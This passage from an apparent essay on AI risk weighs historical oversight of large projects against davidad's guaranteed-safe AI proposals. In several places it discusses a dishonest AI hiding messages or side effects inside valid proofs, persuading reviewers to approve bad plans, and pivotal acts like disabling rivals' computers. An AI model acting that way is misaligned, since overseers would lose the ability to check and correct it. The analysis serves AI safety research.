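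These cases show that people's failure to end the acute risk period so far is weaker evidence that they can't do it by themselves than it might seem. By the same reasoning, a Londoner in 1857 could have wrongly concluded that people couldn't fix the city's sewers. Wentworth's pessimism about checking also weakens the inference, because he believes that the world is full of improvements nobody has made because people don't notice what is wrong with the things they use.

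In item 7 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky writes that people can't solve the problem now because they are "opposed to other actors who don't want to be solved", who are roughly as capable as they are. He concludes that they must resort to an AI that can do things they couldn't figure out for themselves. That conclusion is too quick, because the obstacle he describes is a lack of agreement, and such an AI would remedy a lack of knowledge. An international halt to AI development may be a plan that governments could write, read and carry out but don't agree on.

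He could fairly answer that people die just as surely if governments never agree to a plan as if nobody had thought of one. But the reason a plan fails affects what an AI would have to contribute. An AI could supply labour for a plan that is short of time, or it might make an expensive plan cheap, and in both cases people could still understand the plan. Supplying agreement is more dangerous, because an AI that could talk unwilling governments into a halt could probably also talk its reviewers into approving a bad plan.

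## What the overseers of past world-changing projects understood

Past projects provide another test of premise 2, that a strong enough plan is too complicated to understand or rests on unknown facts. The Manhattan Project, Apollo, the eradication of smallpox and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer all did roughly what their overseers wanted. An American bomb test in 1954 and a Chinese campaign against sparrows went badly wrong, although almost anyone could have understood the plans. The questions for each case are who approved the plan, what they understood, what they took on trust and what surprised them.

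### The Manhattan Project

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium because he thought the United States couldn't risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, calls this decision only the first of many.

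In 1941 a British committee estimated in the MAUD Report that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed wartime research, described the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace that October. Roosevelt then gave a tentative go-ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

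After that, a Top Policy Group made the broad decisions. According to *The Manhattan Project*, its members were Bush, Wallace, the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush and Conant could question physicists on fairly equal terms. Stimson was a lawyer and Marshall a soldier, but the bomb's main mechanism isn't hard to understand. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If enough of the right material comes together quickly enough, it explodes.

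The group had to trust that someone could produce enough of the material. In the summer and autumn of 1942, four processes for separating uranium-235 were still under consideration, and *The Manhattan Project* notes that a full commitment to all four would have caused serious problems. A panel of engineers under Warren Lewis inspected the laboratories and doubted that the electromagnetic process could produce enough. The overseers built a large electromagnetic plant anyway, alongside one that used a different process, so they were hedged against a mistake by their own experts. By 1945 the electromagnetic plant was doing the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

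The overseers also committed gradually. *The Manhattan Project* states that no single decision created the project. Roosevelt approved $500 million in late December 1942, a few weeks after Enrico Fermi's team had produced a controlled chain reaction in Chicago. So they had evidence that the main mechanism worked before they spent most of the money.

Some of the surprises came close to wrecking the project. The scientists had planned a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium from a reactor contains a form that splits by itself, so the bomb would fizzle before the pieces met. They had to reorganise the whole laboratory at Los Alamos around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. That September the first large reactor kept shutting down because it produced xenon-135, a gas that absorbs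 neutrons. The engineers overcame this only because they had cautiously built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

It is hard to know how much Stimson or Wallace understood. The government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, cautions that the written records don't always show what the men involved were thinking, because the records often left out any mention of plutonium or even the bomb for security reasons.

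### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from each fusion might cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the chain reaction work. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon calculated that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

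Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a report dated 1946. They compared the energy burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, since the fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. They had no good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so they used a deliberately high figure. The losses were still larger at every temperature, according to Inside Science. The margin was narrowest at extreme temperatures, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

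This was closer to a guarantee check than a tracing check. The physicists only had to show that one quantity stayed below another, not predict the course of the explosion. But few people could redo the calculation, so the overseers had to trust those who could. Conant watched the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. He wrote afterwards that when the flash lasted longer than he had expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

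The scientists were much worse at predicting the size of the explosion. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, they still thought on 10 July, six days before the test, that the most probable yield was only 4,000 tons of TNT. The test plans covered yields from 100 to 10,000 tons, and the safety provisions went up to 20,000. Guesses in the staff betting pool ranged from zero to 18,000 tons, with perhaps one of 50,000, according to Conant's notes in the National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on the explosives, bet on about 1,000. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls having "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield.

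The official estimate is now 21,000 tons, and the National Security Archive mentions a recent unofficial one of 24,800. The explosion was about five times as large as the yield predicted as most probable, and slightly larger than the safety provisions covered. The calculation about the atmosphere held up because it set a limit with a safety margin, whereas the yield prediction was a best guess.

### Apollo

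President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. NASA hadn't yet decided how to do it, so Congress paid for a goal and a deadline, and the argument about the plan came later.

Engineers were considering three ways to land on the Moon. A single enormous rocket could fly straight to the surface and back. Several smaller rockets could carry parts of a ship into Earth orbit, where the crew would assemble them. Or the main ship could stay in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down in a light lander and then returned to the ship. This third method, lunar orbit rendezvous, saves a great deal of weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stay in lunar orbit.

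Most of NASA's leaders disliked lunar orbit rendezvous at first. In November 1961, John Houbolt, an engineer at one of the agency's research centres, bypassed his superiors and wrote to its associate administrator, Robert Seamans, asking, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" Wernher von Braun, who was in charge of the rockets, accepted Houbolt's method the following June, and NASA chose it in July.

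Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still thought lunar orbit rendezvous was a mistake. If two craft failed to join up in Earth orbit, the crew could come home, but if they failed near the Moon, the men in the lander would die. He and von Braun argued about it in front of Kennedy in September 1962. NASA answered that the other methods were heavier, slower and more expensive, and Kennedy let the agency go ahead.

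Kennedy could follow this dispute without being an engineer. He had to trust the estimates of how often each method would fail, and in 1962 nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit. But NASA practised docking in Earth orbit before relying on it, and in March 1966 astronauts docked with another craft for the first time.

The worst surprise was a fire that killed three astronauts during a test on the ground in January 1967. It was deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of material that burned easily in it, which had nothing to do with the rendezvous. NASA redesigned the cabin before sending up another crew, and landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. Houbolt's method helped in a later surprise, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970 and the crew survived by using the lander as a lifeboat.

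Apollo changed few people's lives, so it is weaker evidence than the other successes about projects with large effects, but it is better evidence about complex ones. Some 400,000 people worked on it, yet its most disputed choice depended mainly on weight and the risk that two spacecraft would fail to rendezvous, and a president could hear both sides from people who knew the subject.

### Smallpox eradication

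The World Health Assembly, in which governments oversee the World Health Organization, approved an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1966, passing the budget of $2.4 million a year by two votes. The delegates knew that the vaccine worked, that the rash made cases easy to recognise, and that survivors were immune. They took it on trust that no animal carried the virus.

The original plan relied mainly on vaccinating at least 80% of the people in each country. Suppose each patient would infect an average of five others if nobody was immune. If a fraction *v* of the population is immune, the average falls to 5(1 − *v*). The disease dies out once this is below one, which happens when *v* is more than 80%.

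That calculation assumes immune people are evenly spread. In crowded parts of India, the disease persisted even where vaccinators had reached the target, because the people they missed tended to live near one another.

William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, found a better method in December 1966, when he didn't have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone. He used missionaries' radios to find out where the cases were and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped before vaccinators had reached the whole population. This method, later called surveillance and containment, works because smallpox spreads slowly and the vaccine can protect people even a few days after they catch the virus. With the same figures, health workers still have to prevent four out of five infections, but only among the people near each patient.

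The change nearly failed for political reasons. From late 1973 more than 100,000 workers searched India house by house, and the number of reported cases rose sharply, partly because the workers were finding more of them. In 1974 the health minister of Bihar state wanted to go back to mass vaccination. By Foege's account, a young Indian doctor objected that when a house is on fire, villagers pour water on that house, not on all the others. The minister allowed another month, and the figures began to improve. India had its last case in May 1975.

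In 1970 doctors in Zaire found a child with monkeypox, a related virus that, unlike smallpox, is carried by animals. Investigators had to make sure it couldn't take the place of smallpox, and found that it spread poorly between people. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967, roughly a third of it from international sources.

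### The Montreal Protocol

The governments that met in Montreal in September 1987 wanted to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator gases that Molina and Rowland had warned about in 1974. Their advisers could explain the main mechanism in two lines:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Sunlight breaks up the CFCs and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

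The negotiators didn't know what had caused the hole in the ozone layer that British scientists had reported over Antarctica in 1985. No model had predicted it, and some researchers blamed winds or the Sun. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause when the governments signed, and the scientists running the flights announced their results about two weeks later.

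As signed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the upper atmosphere, because it only required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. But it also required governments to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts. A two-thirds majority could pass an adjustment, which tightened the limits on gases the treaty already covered and bound every member. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, lists six adjustments and five amendments between 1990 and 2016. The plan that eventually worked came out of these changes, so nobody had to check it in 1987.

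The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due in full at the end of this year. The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusual weather. NOAA's scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

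The ozone layer is recovering more slowly than expected, partly because governments took two assumptions on trust. When they exempted CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically escapes, and find that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They expect recovery at middle latitudes to slip from 2066 to 2073 if the leaks continue.

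That delay would add to earlier ones. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that in 2006 scientists expected ozone-destroying chlorine to return to its old level by 2049. Governments discussed the raw materials again in November 2025 and postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*.

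### Castle Bravo and the sparrows

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The plan was simple. The Atomic Energy Commission and the military would keep ships out of a danger zone, wait for winds that would carry the fallout away from inhabited islands, and detonate the bomb on a reef.

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15 million. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would do almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it into helium, another neutron and tritium, an excellent fuel for a hydrogen bomb. The winds had become less favourable overnight, but the commanders went ahead. Fallout reached islanders on Rongelap, more than 100 miles away, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat,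 one of whom died.

These designers understood their bomb far better than Stimson had understood his, but they left one reaction out of their calculations. Anyone who checked the rest would have found nothing wrong. A calculated limit can also fail because of something left out, so the three physicists were right in 1946 to want more work on the atmosphere.

China's campaign against sparrows was even easier to understand. Sparrows eat grain, so Mao Zedong and the Communist Party's leaders reasoned that killing them would leave more for people. In 1958 they mobilised the whole country against four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Crowds banged pots and drums to keep the sparrows in the air until the birds dropped from exhaustion. People in Beijing killed some 400,000 sparrows in three days.

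But sparrows also eat insects. The ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin had examined the stomachs of hundreds of sparrows and found that the young lived mostly on insects, many of them pests. Other biologists had objected to the idea of killing sparrows in 1956, but criticism became dangerous the following year, when the Party began persecuting people it accused of opposing it. With the sparrows gone, insects damaged the crops. In March 1960, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. By then China was in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Its main causes were collective farming and the state's seizure of grain, and it is uncertain how much the loss of the sparrows contributed.

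### What a plan from an AI would change

None of these overseers worked out what every step of the plan would cause. The successful ones had a correct idea of the main mechanism and could change the plan when something went wrong. This counts against premise 4, the demand for a tracing check, more clearly than against premise 2, because all six plans did rest on facts that the people who approved them didn't know. In the successful cases, people learned enough of those facts along the way.

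Finding out took time, as the table shows.

| Project | What surprised people | How long they took to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Reactor plutonium was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb | About 15 months, until Trinity |
| Apollo | Fire in the cabin | About 20 months, until the next crewed flight |
| Smallpox eradication | Mass vaccination wasn't enough in India | About 20 months, from the first house-to-house searches to the last case |
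| Montreal Protocol | Leaks of exempted raw materials | Still undecided after some 30 years |
| Castle Bravo | Lithium-7 added to the explosion | Too late for the people under the fallout |
| Sparrow campaign | Insects multiplied | About two years |

If the first developers have AGI to themselves for three months, the low end of Yudkowsky's range, they won't have time to make any of these corrections. With two years, the high end, they might manage one or two.

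The errors were also survivable, at least for the world as a whole. The exception would have been a fire in the atmosphere, and the physicists looked in advance for a limit that would prevent one. A plan for ending the acute risk period could be as dangerous, but nobody has reduced its dangers to a comparison of two rates, as the physicists did for the fire.

All the planners were human, and most of them could be questioned or fired. Compton also knew that Bethe would die too if the bomb ignited the atmosphere. An AI might have no such stake in the result. Even so, the overseers of the Manhattan Project failed to notice that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on implosion at Los Alamos, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. He didn't confess until 1950. His calculations were sound because he wanted the bomb to work. If he had wanted it to fail, his colleagues might have caught his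 deliberate errors, but their trust in him would have made that harder.

The overseers also look better in hindsight because people who list world-changing projects tend to remember successes, such as smallpox eradication, and leave out failures. In 1955, the World Health Assembly approved a campaign to eradicate malaria. Workers would spray the insides of houses with DDT to kill mosquitoes, and the disease would die out once too few mosquitoes were left to spread it. The delegates could understand this plan as easily as they later understood the smallpox plan. But mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, money ran short, and in 1969 the Assembly gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future. A list that omits such failures can't show how often plans fail when their overseers understand them equally well.

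## AI systems with bounded tasks and mathematical guarantees

If people can't correct an AI's plan as they go, they need another way to avoid the tracing check that premise 4 demands. The most developed proposal is from davidad, who published a first version in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It applies a guarantee check to actions instead of theorems. People agree on a mathematical description of the world and on limits to what may happen in it. The AI must then prove that its plan will almost certainly stay within those limits, and a computer checks the proof, so nobody has to follow the plan itself.

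The name comes from *The Open Agency Model*, in which the researcher Eric Drexler argues that AI should do important work the way an organisation does. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out small steps with budgets and deadlines, so no single system both chooses a plan and executes it.

### From a world-model to a week's work

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains the many components of Davidad's version in plainer terms. They can be summarized in six steps.

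1. *Build a world-model.* AI systems turn scientific knowledge into a mathematical model of how the world responds to actions. Experts review each change, much as programmers review code. Other AI systems look for events that the model allows but the experts would find very surprising.
2. *Agree on limits.* Representatives of the people affected decide what must not happen, and AI systems help them write it in the model's language. Some of these systems search for futures that respect the limits but that people would hate.
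3. *Search for a policy.* A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. Developers train an AI to find a good one inside the model, as a chess program learns by playing against itself.
4. *Check the bound.* A formally verified program checks a proof that the chance of the policy breaking the limits is below a stated figure.
5. *Review it together.* Software calculates what each group would gain from each acceptable policy and proposes a compromise. The representatives compare it with what would happen otherwise and vote on whether to use it.
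6. *Deploy it for a limited time.* The top-level policy hands out tasks to narrower systems. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top level and a minute for the narrow systems. When the time is up, the system shuts down and people can start again.

People have to understand the world-model but not the policy. Davidad compares this to Go, where the rules are simple but the best programs play at a level no one understands. He expects the model to consist mostly of known science, and the superhuman ingenuity to go into engineering. If he is right, premise 2 is much weaker, because the AI's plan could be brilliant without relying on unknown laws of nature.

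Nobody can write a single model that is exactly right, so davidad wants a set of models wide enough to include something close to the truth. The policy has to stay within the limits under every model in the set. One commenter on his post explained that this could defeat a dishonest planner because, whatever trick a hostile AI tries, at least one model should show the harm, and the proof will then fail. But the set also has to be narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The commenter thought that much of the difficulty was hidden in this balance, and that if the idea worked, somebody should be able to demonstrate it in a toy example.

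### The four hypotheses

Davidad lists four things that would have to be true for the plan to work.

- *Scientific Sufficiency.* Developers can train a world-model that is accurate enough for ending the acute risk period, and that a group of people fully understands, in the way that scientists understand existing science.
- *Deontic Sufficiency.* ("Deontic" means to do with duty and permission.) There is a set of limits that people can understand, that a policy can keep to, and that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely.
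- *Model-Checking Feasibility.* Developers will be able to train policies that a verified program can check against the model and the limits, and this will happen soon enough for a powerful coalition to gain by switching to them.
- *Time-Bounded Optimization.* Developers can train AI systems to do well within a fixed period without locking in effects that people can't later undo.

He is fairly confident of the fourth and finds the others plausible. He also thinks that if any of them were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right for the third hypothesis, because nobody would deploy the system without the proof, but it is much less clear for the first two. If the model lacks an important fact, or the limits omit an important harm, the computer may still accept a valid proof. For example, a proof based on a 1930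 world-model without the reactions between chlorine and ozone would have shown the new refrigerators to be safe.

### An island's electricity

A hypothetical example shows how the work would be divided. An island gets its electricity through a cable from the mainland, and has a backup generator and a battery that supplies power while the generator starts. An AI controller charges the battery when electricity is cheap and sells the stored power when electricity is expensive. The islanders worry that it will sell too much and leave them without power.

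They read and approve five statements. The first four are the world-model and the fifth is the limit.

- The island never uses more than 10 megawatts.
- The cable breaks at most once a week, and the chance that it breaks at all in a given week is at most 1 in 100.
- When the cable breaks, the generator takes over within six minutes. The chance that it fails to do so is at most 1 in 100.
- The two failures are independent.
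- The chance of a blackout in the coming week must be at most 1 in 10,000.

Supplying 10 megawatts for six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, takes 1 megawatt-hour. The computer therefore checks a proof that, while the cable is working, the controller never lets the battery fall below 1 megawatt-hour, whatever happens to prices and demand. If the proof is valid, the island loses power only when the cable breaks and the generator also fails, which has a chance of at most 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The proof covers every situation the model allows, including ones nobody has imagined, so people don't need to understand why the controller makes each purchase of electricity.

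The islanders still have to think hard about the five statements. The fourth is the weak one, because a flood could cut the cable and disable the generator at the same time. If such a flood happens in one week out of 1,000, the real risk is at least ten times the certified one, even though the proof contains no error.

A limit for a more general system would need to cover more than blackouts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), davidad's programme thesis, gives an example in which the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be less than 1 in 10,000. Without that comparison, the limit would also count accidents that the AI had no part in.

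### Whether the model covers reality

Dalrymple developed the idea further with sixteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They describe a family of approaches with three parts: a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that testing can't replace a guarantee, because testers may miss a serious flaw and an AI might behave well only while being tested.

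Three months later Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

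Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers using leading methods simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but points out that a model can be vague and still true. The islanders don't need to predict how much electricity anyone will use if they know that the total will stay below 10 megawatts. Similarly, she argues, someone could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and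 show that none of them lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds sharply criticizes biological proposals of this sort. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares one to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Ammann's method seems to need a complete and accurate account of how thousands of proteins interact, which nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which is much easier but doesn't protect anyone from new pathogens.

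The 2024 paper gives a formula for how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the island's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the chance of an error at some point in the week is about 1%, a hundred times the blackout risk the islanders agreed to. Over a year, the chance of an error is about 41%. Not every error would cause a blackout, but a very small bound on the risk is of little use unless people are at least as sure of the model.

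The formula also shows why time limits help. As further safeguards, Ammann adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and a simple backup controller. On the island, the backup might just keep the battery full. Before each decision, the computer then has to prove only that the backup could still take over safely afterwards, not that the main controller will act safely all week. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and the monitor checks whether they still hold, so one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was unfair to object that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The backup, however, is useful only if there is a safe state to return to, and a plan to disable other developers' computers might pass a point after which no such state exists.

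Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the proof hold for every case. This works when people's choices, such as switching on a kettle, have limited effects. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write such a list for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann says the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

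Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about the model with a more general argument that an AI is dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if accurate enough models of the world were possible. But an AI's own model might be far too complicated for people to review. They acknowledge that accuracy and clarity may conflict in models of human behaviour.

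### Whether people can state the limits

"Harm" has no exact definition, and an AI that searches hard for the best policy will exploit any gap between the written limit and what people meant. For example, if the islanders define a blackout as a total loss of power, the controller might leave every house with just enough power for one light bulb.

Davidad argues that a few conservative limits can rule out the worst outcomes, so people don't need to write down everything they value. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hopes to define many of the limits as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the boundary of a person's body. An AI under such limits probably couldn't cure anyone's cancer, because that would mean crossing the body's boundary, but it could protect people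 from violence and pandemics.

The comparison works because doctors know that sound damages hearing mainly through loudness, but nobody has a list of the ways a powerful AI could damage a civilisation. Kolly and Segerie add that partial limits might be good enough for a few weeks but risky for decades. Short deployments also help, although some harms take longer than a week to appear.

Ammann notes that other approaches to AI safety also have to turn human intentions into something a machine can follow, and that outsiders can at least inspect written limits. This is an advantage over an AI whose developers can't say exactly what goals it has learned. But as in Wentworth's refrigerator example, reviewers can easily overlook a missing limit, and here much more is at stake.

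### Whether the proofs scale

A grid controller may contain a neural network with millions of parameters. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022. Dickson thought AI might help with proofs, but that most of the difficulty came earlier, in modelling and specification.

Events have supported him on both points. AI systems have become extremely good at finding formal proofs, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, while nobody has published a world-model of the kind davidad described. It is also harder to prove things about machines that act in the physical world than about numbers. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann warns that it may be intractable to find an exact proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She favours learned certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that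 are hard to find but much easier to check, and whose existence implies that the system is stable.

If many policies satisfy the limits, a dishonest AI could also give a valid proof for one that contains a hidden message or a subtle side effect. Ammann's 2025 reply suggests asking for a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which leaves it almost no room for tricks. Such a system would be close to Arbital's device that outputs only whether a theorem is provable. Few practical problems have just one acceptable solution, but Ammann says developers could settle for limiting how much choice the AI has.

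### The robot factory

A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post asked how anyone could use the approach to run a highly efficient factory that makes robots and prove it safe. The reviewer considered this close to the minimum that a useful AI should be able to do, and thought it very implausible that the approach would work for it.

The factory is a good test because it has nearly all the difficulties that the island avoids. The islanders care about one number, the charge in a battery. A factory has moving arms, human workers, software updates and suppliers, and a proof that no worker will get hurt doesn't cover what the robots it makes do after somebody buys them. If the limits ignore that later use, the guarantee misses the largest danger, but if they include it, the model has to cover every home and workplace where a robot might end up.

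Davidad's supporters could answer that the factory doesn't need a single proof. They could prove separately that each robot stays below a certain speed and force, that it runs only approved software, and that the factory makes no more than an agreed number of robots. These limits are useful, and engineers already prove similar things about aircraft controls. But they are limits on the parts, and combining them to show that the robots can't cause a catastrophe raises the same problem as Critch's immune system.

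The reviewer also wanted to see small prototypes before more abstract mathematics. One of the post's two authors later agreed, and called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such approaches more widely to policymakers. They had hoped for a demonstration in a simple video game within months, but it hadn't appeared after two years. ARIA, the British agency that funds davidad's work, later invited proposals for one.

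### Competing with AI that has no guarantee

Kolly and Segerie expected the plan to be slow and expensive. The major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and perhaps much longer. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the costs fall over time, because developers can reuse a world-model and a set of limits for each new system. Developers would benefit from this only if they stayed in business until the world-model was finished.

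In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple models the problem as a simple game between two rivals. Each can commit to guaranteed AI or race ahead without guarantees. A catastrophe is worth 0, and winning the race with an AI that turns out to be safe is worth 1. He assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe from unguaranteed AI and 0.6% from guaranteed AI. A side that commits to guaranteed AI has a 5% chance of beating one that races, and a side that loses to a safe but unguaranteed AI keeps 10% of the value. He also assumes that ending the acute risk period takes ten years, during which guaranteed AI yields about 17% of what unguaranteed AI would. The table shows one side's expected payoffs.

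| | The rival uses guaranteed AI | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It uses guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| It races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so neither gains by switching alone, whether both are cautious or both are racing. With these figures, a side should choose caution only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous both sides think racing is. With the other figures unchanged, if the chance of catastrophe from unguaranteed AI is below about 34%, racing is the better choice even against a cautious rival. If it is above about 93%, caution is the better choice even against a reckless one. A government that puts the risk at 10% would therefore turn down the bargain, however good the proofs were. The game also has only two players, and each additional developer might race.

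The law could change the incentives. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes banning AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, as the United States bans the sale of medicines without such bounds. Governments would have to agree on the ban and enforce it.

### Whether guaranteed AI would be strong enough

Under Premise 1, a plan must stop every other developer from causing a catastrophe, and a safe AI doesn't do that just by being safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions aren't enough unless people implement them globally. Drexler likewise writes that safety may need a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

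An AI with mathematical guarantees might still end the acute risk period by carrying out a pivotal act itself. Davidad's original post mentions an AI that builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. Kolly and Segerie give tiny robots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples. The stakeholders would choose between such options. Some time later, one of the two writers still considered Davidad's plan the only one that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act in a fairly democratic way, but thought it probably wouldn't happen in time.

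Those examples are some of the hardest cases for a guarantee. Ammann rules out chatbots, and a persuasive chatbot would act directly on human psychology. A guarantee for tiny robots would require a model of nearly everything they might touch. The approach is best suited to tasks such as running a grid or a supply chain, which wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky could reasonably call this another version of his safe-but-useless tradeoff.

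The guarantee is still a serious answer to premise 4. Where the model is good and the limits are clear, people can safely approve a policy they can't understand. But they do have to understand the model, which for a pivotal act might be as hard to check as the plan.

Alternatively, many modest systems could together make the world harder to attack. This is closer to a pivotal process, and it has become the main aim of the largest project based on davidad's ideas.

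### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made davidad the director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In his thesis for the programme, first published in February 2024, he proposed a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes this as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed guardrails.

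The programme had three parts. Researchers would create a language and software for world-models, limits and proofs. A new or existing institution would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these tools. Other teams would try the gatekeeper on real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid. Davidad's most ambitious hope was for scientists worldwide to agree that AI with mathematical guarantees could make humanity safe from rogue AI within 15 years, and earn enough money in the meantime for rivals to accept the wait.

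In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes davidad's explanation that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to the software tools.

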